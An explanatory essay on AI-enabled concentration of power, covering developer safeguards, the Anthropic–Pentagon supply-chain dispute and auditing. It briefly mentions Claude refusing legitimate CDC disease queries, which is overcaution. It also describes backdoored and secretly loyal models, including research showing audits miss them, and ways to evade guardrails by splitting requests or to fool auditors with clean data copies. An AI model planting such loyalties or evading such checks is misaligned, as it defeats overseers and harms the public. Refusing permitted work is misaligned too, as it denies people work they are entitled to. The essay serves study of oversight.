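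How widely an AI ability should be shared depends on the ability. The most relevant one for non-agentic AI is strategic advice, since giving advice doesn't take an agent. Forethought would usually share this ability with everyone. If an opposition party has an AI adviser as good as the president's, it can ask what the president is likely to try next and prepare for it. Where making the ability public would be too dangerous, Forethought would still give it to employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

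For cyber abilities, Forethought recommends giving access first to people who secure critical systems and widening it later, while several parties monitor how these defenders use the abilities. Project Glasswing started with such defenders, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* has since announced wider access to a later version of the model. But Anthropic, a private company, chose the defenders, and once GLM-5.3 was available, nobody could restrict such abilities to a trusted group.

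Forethought opposes sharing AI's military abilities widely, because a design for a new weapon is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. It proposes that several government bodies, including the legislature and the executive, oversee how these abilities are developed and used. The public would have no direct access, so its protection would depend on whether those bodies are willing to stop each other.

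### What did 272 experts think?

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

On average, the experts who rated "power centralization" gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11% chance with practical, affordable countermeasures. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

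The 18% covers more than coups. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and an outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

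The experts rated competition among the five most severe risks, because companies and countries in a race may release unsafe systems. They expected countermeasures to help more with this risk, cutting the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7%. One expert thought power centralisation might be the hardest risk to reduce, because AI's developers can often profit most from it, which strengthens their position further. Yet for most of the 24 risks, the panel gave the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, which also have the most power to gain.

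## Can AI developers control who uses their systems, and for what?

AI developers have a fair amount of control over members of the public who use a system on the developers' own computers. They have much less control over a government that runs its own copy. They can restrain their own executives only if other people in the company can refuse or expose an order. In 2026 Anthropic tried to use a contract to forbid two military uses of its models. The US government responded by labelling the company a security risk, and two courts have since ruled on that label, one for Anthropic and one for the government.

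### Checking customers and limiting their access

A developer can ask customers to prove who they are with a passport, a company registration or a bank account. This deters people who need to stay anonymous and makes it harder for banned customers to return. Identity checks work as well for non-agentic AI as for agents, because they verify the customer, not the system. But the official at the interior ministry would pass them, because the ministry is what it claims to be. The checks also don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers, since they don't need an account.

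Developers can also give customers different levels of access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. For non-agentic AI, the most useful limit may be on quantity, because mass surveillance requires a huge number of answers that each look harmless. To profile 250 million adults in a year, a ministry would need about 685,000 profiles a day, while a law firm might need 200 summaries a day. A cap of 1,000 a day would stop the ministry without affecting the law firm, unless the ministry could open 685 accounts, which identity checks would make harder.

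In practice a ministry would negotiate its own terms, which might well be looser than other customers'. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. Its terms had fewer restrictions than those for commercial customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

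Developers can have good reasons to give governments looser terms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, studies dangerous diseases and so has to ask about them. In 2025 it was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But looser terms also mean that tiered access protects the public less well from the state than from criminals.

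### What can a usage policy do?

A usage policy lists the uses a developer forbids, and customers agree to it when they sign up. It can forbid a purpose, which helps with non-agentic AI because the same output can serve very different purposes. A city could use a ranking of households to deliver food aid, and the police could use the same ranking to decide whose door to knock on first.

A developer often can't find out what customers use its system for. A usage policy mainly restrains customers who think the developer might catch them and who have something to lose if it sues them or cuts them off. That probably includes a bank, but it doesn't include a secret police force that runs the model on its own computers.

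The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

### What do the developers tell their models to refuse?

Developers can also train a model to refuse. They usually start from a model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave, including what it should refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude not to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. Until now, seizing power has needed people's cooperation. Anthropic worries that AI could replace those people, so it wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

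OpenAI addresses similar issues in its Model Spec. In the version it released in late 2025, OpenAI said that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and that it wouldn't allow uses that erode people's participation in civic life.

Anthropic prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. This is one of a few "hard constraints", which Claude must never break. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic leaves less extreme cases to Claude's judgement. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, voters and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly.

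A model often can't answer those questions, sensible as they are. It should refuse if the official asks which residents will join a protest so that the police can detain them beforehand, but it should probably help if the official asks how many people each district will send so that the railway can run extra trains. Both answers require much the same calculation, and the model has only the official's statement of what the answer is for.

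A non-agentic chatbot can refuse a request, because refusing doesn't require a plan. A pure predictor such as Scientist AI needs a separate guardrail to do this.

Refusals restrain ordinary users and most of the developer's own staff, but whoever controls the training can both retrain the model and rewrite its specification. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make Anthropic's constitution hard to amend, because people will need to fix its mistakes. But he criticises Anthropic for leaving open who is in charge of amending it. The promise that Claude will refuse even Anthropic therefore lasts only as long as Anthropic is willing to keep it. The constitution also applies only to the company's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

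### What can monitoring catch?

Finally, developers monitor how people use their systems. Software scores requests and answers in real time, and staff later review the logs of suspicious accounts. OpenAI's published cases, such as the proposal for a model to warn of Uyghur travellers, came from accounts it had banned.

Monitoring works best when customers use a model often and on the developer's own computers. Non-agentic AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because everything the system does is in its answers, whereas an agent may leave traces across dozens of other websites and machines. But the harm comes later, when people use those answers. A developer might see in its logs that someone asked for a ranking of residents, but never learn that the police used it to make arrests.

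Claude Gov's monitoring was much weaker than the commercial version's. It gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitoring couldn't block anything. The Pentagon has an obvious reason to keep a private company from reading its secret plans, but this means that only someone inside the government, or an inspector with security clearance, could review the logs.

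More monitoring also creates a new source of power. A developer that keeps and reads the conversations of a billion people has a surveillance system of its own, and a government could order it to hand over the records. Deleting them after a week would protect users but destroy evidence of any misuse discovered a month later. One compromise is to keep the records encrypted and require a written reason and the approval of two people in different departments for each search.

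### Who sets the threshold on a guardrail?

Bengio's proposed guardrail would do the refusing for a predictor such as Scientist AI. If H is the specified harm and t the threshold, it blocks an answer when

P(H | answer) − P(H | no answer) > t.

Suppose the official asks the AI where a union leader will be on Friday evening. The guardrail estimates a 2% chance that the police will unlawfully arrest the leader within a month if the AI doesn't answer, and a 9% chance if it does. Answering raises the estimated risk by seven percentage points, so the guardrail would block the answer if its threshold were five points but not if it were ten.

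If the answer is worth B and the harm would cost C, the answer does more good than harm when the increase in the probability of harm, multiplied by C, is less than B. A simple choice for the threshold t is therefore B/C. If the answer is worth $1,000 to the user and an unlawful arrest does $100,000 of damage, the threshold should be 1%.

The result depends heavily on whose harm counts. An official who doesn't care about the union leader would set C at zero, and then no increase in risk would be too large. An official who wants the arrest would count it as a benefit. So the person who gains from the answer shouldn't choose the threshold. A developer is a better choice than the ministry, but it loses customers if it blocks too many answers, which gives it a reason to set the threshold too high. A legislature could set a maximum threshold and let developers choose a lower one, though this would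 offer little protection where the ruler controls the legislature.

Someone also has to define the harm, and that may matter more than the threshold. If the definition covers only unlawful arrests and the government bans union meetings, arresting people for attending them becomes lawful. The guardrail's estimated probability of harm then falls to almost zero, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

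A user could also get around the threshold by splitting a plan into small steps. Twenty answers that each raise the risk by two points would all pass a five-point threshold, though together they might raise it by 40. The guardrail also has to estimate the chance of rare events. There are many records of fraud to learn from but few of coups, and none of a coup that relied on advanced AI, so the guardrail's estimates will probably be least accurate for the outcomes that matter most here.

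### Controls on the developer's own staff

Developers' employees can often do things that no customer can, such as changing the training data, copying the weights or running a model without its guardrails. Banks and other companies have long used rules against abuse by insiders, and developers could apply four of them to AI.

The first is multi-party approval, which prevents anyone from taking a dangerous step alone. Suppose 20 people can approve a change to a model's safeguards, and two of them would do whatever the chief executive asked. If the rules require one approver, chosen at random, the chief executive has a 10% chance of getting a loyal one. If they require two, the chance that both are loyal is about 0.5%. But if the chief executive can choose the approvers, the chance is 100% in both cases, so how approvers are chosen matters more than how many are required.

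Separation of duties gives different people control over different parts of a process. For example, the engineer who trains a model doesn't decide whether to release it, and the manager who grants access can't edit the log of who used it. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model secretly would need help from people in several departments. This safeguard, like a ruler's need for cooperation, would fail if AI replaced the people whose help is needed.

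Developers also need to limit the use of models without guardrails. They usually keep versions that they haven't trained to refuse, so that they can test what malicious users could do with the model. A developer could give only named people access to these versions, for specific experiments and a fixed period, and record every request. Such limits are especially important for Scientist AI, because its Predictor will answer every question for anyone who can run it without the guardrail.

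Finally, developers can take a fingerprint of a model's weights. A standard formula such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different string. A hospital that knows the fingerprint of the model inspectors approved can check that it is running the same one. With Scientist AI, the fingerprint would also have to cover the guardrail's code and threshold, since an insider could change those without changing the weights.

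A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the model since someone approved it. If an insider had already trained the model to secretly serve one person or group (a "secret loyalty"), the fingerprint would still match, and auditors would have to find the loyalty.

These controls work best against a rogue engineer. They are weaker against a chief executive who can dismiss the people who must give approval, and weaker still against a government that takes over the company. Even then, the chief executive or government would have to overrule or replace several people, some of whom might tell others what was happening.

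### What did the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about?

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Lethal autonomous warfare needs AI agents, but non-agentic AI could do most of the surveillance.

Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

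If both sides meant what they said, they mostly agreed about what the military should do, but disagreed about who should decide and whether existing law was enough. The legal question matters in practice because agencies can already buy personal data that they would need a warrant to demand. A ban on "mass surveillance" might prohibit AI analysis of that data, which a promise to obey the law might still allow.

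The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. That law lets the government compel companies to supply it. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of the cases, pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

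Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

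*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, reports that government lawyers later described a narrower ban to the court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By then, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had asked the company what the announcement meant for them.

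### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. It said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that OpenAI would keep running its own safeguards.

That sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for, but a clause that forbids surveillance only where the law already forbids it adds little, and a government that changed the law or its interpretation would loosen the contract too. Safeguards that the developer runs could be more useful than Anthropic's unenforceable terms, if they let OpenAI see and block forbidden requests. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to was "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his company's customer,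 so his opinion is weak evidence. The public can't observe how the safeguards work on military systems, so it can't check whether he was right.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had given different courts the power to review decisions under the two laws.

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
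| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing before imposing the penalties. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

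The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the Pentagon free to use "the AI vendor of its choice". The ruling therefore stops the government from punishing Anthropic in this way but does not require it to accept Anthropic's limits. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) adds that Judge Lin left open whether a company's decisions about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. A company that refused without speaking publicly might therefore have less protection than one that also gave interviews.

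The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's systems. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority thought it didn't matter that Anthropic can't access models it has already delivered, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each of them. Anthropic's motives didn't matter either, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

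Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Samuel Morse argues in Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will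 probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against an injunction that Lin issued in March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

### Should elected officials decide?

The government mainly argues that voters choose the people who run the armed forces and did not elect Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Katsas made the same point more calmly, saying that it is the president and the defence secretary "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as The Next Web's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports.

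This is a serious argument whether or not Anthropic's two limits were wise. If an AI company forbade the army to use its models to defend a particular ally, most people would object to a company making foreign policy. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An army that builds its planning around a model can't easily replace it in the middle of a war. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority feared models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

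Amodei accepted part of this. He said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto. A supplier that declines one kind of work becomes a real obstacle to the government only if there is no one else to do it. The government can reasonably refuse to buy on the supplier's terms, but punishing the supplier's other business is harder to justify on democratic grounds.

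"Elected officials" also includes members of Congress, not just the president and a defence secretary he appointed. Congress could pass a law banning or permitting AI surveillance of Americans, and that law would have a much better claim to represent voters than a company's terms or a department's contract. The argument from elections is weakest in the cases that matter most for concentration of power. If an official who claimed a mandate from voters used surveillance to stop the opposition from organising, voters would find it harder to withdraw that mandate.

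### How much protection does a contract give?

Anthropic's contract couldn't have stopped the Pentagon from secretly using Claude for surveillance, because Anthropic had no way of detecting it. Its limits would have restrained only officials who chose to honour them or feared that a colleague would reveal a breach.

A contract also protects the public only if other suppliers insist on similar terms. If each of five capable suppliers had an 80% chance of refusing domestic surveillance work, independently of the others, all five would refuse about 33% of the time. If the label on Anthropic scared them enough to lower each one's chance of refusing to 50%, all five would refuse about 3% of the time. Anthropic expected the measures against it to cost billions of dollars in 2026 if they stayed in place, and other suppliers will have noticed. A government that found a downloadable model good enough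 for the job could do the work without any of these suppliers.

Unlike quiet agreement, the refusal did make the terms of military AI contracts public before most people knew there was anything to argue about. The emails and the four-page memo behind the designation became evidence in court, and the Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. Congress, journalists and later administrations can now hold it to that statement, but only if someone can find out what the Pentagon does.

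## What can audits reveal about misuse by the people in charge?

Audits can reveal much of this misuse if auditors see what people ask an AI system to do. Tests of the model alone would usually miss it, because the model works as its owner intends. Outside audits in 2026 mostly examine whether models might misbehave on their own, and they barely cover governments' secret use of AI.

### The model, its use and the organisation

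An auditor can examine a model, the way people use it, or the organisation that controls it. Suppose an auditor visits an interior ministry where an official has ranked residents by how likely they are to protest.

| What the inspector audits | Main question | Evidence | Finding at the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Does it favour someone? | Test answers, training data, the model's internals | The predictions are accurate and unbiased |
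| Its use | Who asked for what? | Logs of requests and answers | The official asked for a list of likely protesters |
| The organisation | Who can change the rules? | Permissions, approval records, interviews | The official can loosen the guardrail alone |

The model passes its audit, and a perfectly honest predictor would pass most easily. The audit of the organisation exposes a weakness, but only the logs show whether the official exploited it. Auditing the model would reveal more if it were an AI agent, because an agent makes some of the harmful decisions itself. With non-agentic AI, people make those decisions, and their requests are often the best record of them.

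The inspector has to compare the list with other records to learn what happened to it afterwards. If the police arrested 200 people in the week before a march, and 180 of them were in the top 1% of the list, the police almost certainly used the list.

### When every request looks innocent

An official who expects an audit can divide the misuse into pieces that look harmless. Suppose a country has 400 judges, 40 of whom ruled against the government last year. Over six months, staff at the tax office ask an AI system to summarise the tax files of 20 judges. Each request looks like a routine check, so an auditor who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

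If the staff had picked judges at random, about two of the 20 would have ruled against the government. The chance of six or more is about 1%, so six would justify asking the tax office for its reasons, though an inspector who made 100 such comparisons would expect about one such result by luck. The chance of 12 or more is less than one in ten million, so 12 would be very hard to explain innocently.

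To notice this, the auditor has to group the requests by the person they concern rather than the person who made them, since ten clerks might each have checked only two judges. The auditor also needs to know how the judges ruled, which isn't in the logs, and has to think of comparing the rulings with the requests. An official who chose targets for a less obvious reason, such as their family ties to an opposition donor, might escape notice.

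### How someone could plant a secret loyalty

Auditing the model matters when someone has tampered with it, for example by training it to be secretly loyal to one person or group. Forethought compares such a model to a human spy because it would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing someone else's interests.

Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most dangerous source of secret loyalties. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI and tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually an army buys robots that obey the chief executive. This scenario requires AI agents that can do research, but one engineer could plant a secret loyalty in a non-agentic model by adding examples to its training data.

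Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the model, but warns that they may still fail if the project is technically far ahead of its overseers. Researchers have shown that a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger, can survive safety training, and that training against the backdoor can teach the model to hide it better.

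### Can auditors find what someone has hidden?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores models' answers during training, and to conceal that objective. One supposed flaw was that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

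Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and didn't find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret.

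The test was small, with only four teams and one model. That model had a problem to find, so the test can't show how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a model that didn't. But it suggests that auditors' access matters a great deal.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested something closer to the political case in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained small open models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The training examples included similar conversations about other politicians, in which the model refused.

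The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and almost never in the others. The researchers then tried five ways of getting the model to reveal itself, such as asking it directly or writing the start of its answer for it. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
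| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 17% |

The zeros come from 3,150 answers by seven models. An automated auditor that held whole conversations did no better at those levels. When the researchers told it who the politician was and what situation activated the loyalty, it drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so even loyal-looking behaviour was hard to interpret.

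Reading the training data worked much better. Another AI model rated random samples of 100 conversations and picked out planted examples, although it became less precise as they made up a smaller share of the data. At the smallest share, 3.125%, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one planted example.

A careful saboteur could use far fewer documents. Lamerton and Roger cite a study in which about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If the training data held 250 million documents, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.01% chance of including one of the 250, so the auditor would need software to check everything. The saboteur could also deceive the auditor with a clean copy of the data, unless the developer had recorded a fingerprint of the real data before training began.

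The planted examples in this experiment encouraged political violence, which is easy to recognise. A document that makes one party's economic record look slightly better would be much harder to pick out.

### Can a system without goals be secretly loyal?

A non-agentic system can be secretly loyal in the sense that its outputs favour someone, even though it has no goals. Suppose an insider removes most reports of failed projects by the president's allies from a predictor's training data. The predictor would then overestimate the allies' chances of success, and ministers who relied on it would give them more contracts. A company that sold slanted forecasts to 50 governments could influence all of them without using agentic AI.

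Bengio and colleagues' main theorem about their Predictor doesn't rule this out, because the theorem covers only errors that arise by accident in training, and an insider can introduce errors on purpose.

One test is to change the name in a question and keep the facts the same. If a predictor gives a bribery allegation a 20% chance of being true when it concerns an ally of the president, but 60% when the same evidence concerns a rival, something is probably wrong. Lamerton and Roger used a similar check. When they knew exactly what to look for, their questions drew loyal answers 18% of the time for the favoured politician, compared with 4% to 8% for four others.

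Another test compares forecasts with what happened. If the true probability is p and the slant is d, the auditor needs roughly

n = 7.84 × p(1 − p)/d²

forecasts about the favoured group to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant at the usual 5% significance level. For events with an even chance of happening, a slant of ten percentage points takes about 200 forecasts to detect, and a slant of five points takes about 800. A ministry that forecasts thousands of crop yields could run this test every year. It wouldn't help with coups, which are too rare, or with questions such as whether a judge is corrupt, which may never get a reliable answer.

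A predictor should be easier to audit than a scheming agent in one respect, because it has no motive to recognise a test and behave better during it. But whoever trains it can slant its predictions only in a narrow situation, such as the last month before an election, and an auditor would miss the slant unless they thought to test that situation.

### What do outside auditors get to see?

Auditors would need request logs, training data and the model's internals to cover the model, its use and the organisation. They would also need independence from the developer and the right to publish what they find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has come closest to this, and its access grew quickly in 2026.

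METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might be misaligned. The companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how their staff used and monitored AI.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It then published an updated review that accounted for expected changes to the report, along with an explanation of how the two reviews differed.

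In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The reviewers tended to agree, but mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough damage, not because the safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. But the reviewers saw only Anthropic's own account of its systems, so they couldn't check what it left out.

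Anthropic supplied a good deal of other private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic goes further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and argued that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The team has six members, with company laptops and desks, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

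| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR can see | What Anthropic can do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it (it did neither) |
| November review | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redact private information, though METR may disclose that it did |
| Embedded team | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Redact narrow categories, such as customer data, but not veto it |

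The exception for customer data is reasonable because it protects records such as a hospital's, but misuse by a customer would show up in the same data. If METR found a police force using Claude to rank dissidents, Anthropic might be able to keep the force's name out of the report. METR could object publicly to the redaction but couldn't reveal the name.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR also admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

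METR's published criticism is some evidence against the charge that these ties have silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an audit that depends on the company's permission is least reliable when the person under suspicion runs the company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

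### What does the White House Accord require?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside auditing to more of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. In early December they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027, they are also to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

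These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. He said that the boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). That could restrain a chief executive whose board is willing to act, but nobody has promised to publish the reports.

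The accord is also mainly about misaligned models. The companies' controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An official who asks for a list of protesters is using the model in an expected way, so these controls wouldn't flag the request.

Auditors may be in an awkward position if they discover misuse by the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. One of his vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The officials who oversee the accord come from departments with some of the most secret uses of AI, though this doesn't show that they would interfere.

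### Why is there no test for concentration of power?

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties for every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that failed. Amodei also discusses seizures of power at length in the essay, but proposes no test for them.

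There are good reasons for this. A test for biological weapons measures what a model can do, but whether a ranking of households is dangerous depends on who uses it. A government that could block models for threatening the balance of power might also block the one its opponents rely on. Amodei would let the government block models only over the four risks, and wants safeguards against political favouritism.

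Auditors could test for concentration of power even if no one had the right to block a model. They could check whether the model refuses to help plan a coup, whether anyone can run it without leaving logs, and whether two or more people must approve a change to its safeguards. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make models break their rules against helping with coups.

Existing standards do little to test for misuse by the people in charge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest. Its signatories must assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code mentions concentration of power among the other risks they should consider, but sets no test for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 profile of generative AI lists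 12 risks, and concentration of power isn't among them. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for what, but it doesn't test whether the organisation's leaders could misuse the AI.

Companies' own reports have a similar gap. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) concentrates on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The closest it comes to discussing secret loyalties is a claim, no more than a page long, that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low.

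### Auditing secret government use

Auditors who rely on a developer's access can't check uses of the model that are hidden from the developer. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude Gov, so an outsider with an employee's access couldn't see them either. An auditor would need a security clearance and a legal right to the logs.

Intelligence agencies already have such auditors, and their record is mixed. The FBI can search a database of messages that US agencies collect by targeting foreigners abroad. Justice Department auditors reviewed these searches, and a court opinion released in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper ones. One FBI analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only eight of whom had strong enough links to suspected foreign influence to justify a search. The FBI later required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches, and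 its searches for Americans fell by more than 90% in a year, though one unusually large cyber investigation had inflated the earlier figure.

This was the kind of use audit that matters for non-agentic AI, because the database had worked properly and the misuse was in the requests. The auditors could find the misuse because the FBI kept logs that they were entitled to read. But they worked for the FBI's parent department, and the public didn't learn of the searches until at least two years later.

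Agencies can also mislead their overseers, deliberately or not. In 2009 the National Security Agency admitted to its supervising court that it had been checking phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the legal standard. The court had believed for almost three years that all of them did. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency staff had improperly entered computer files used by Senate investigators who were examining the CIA.

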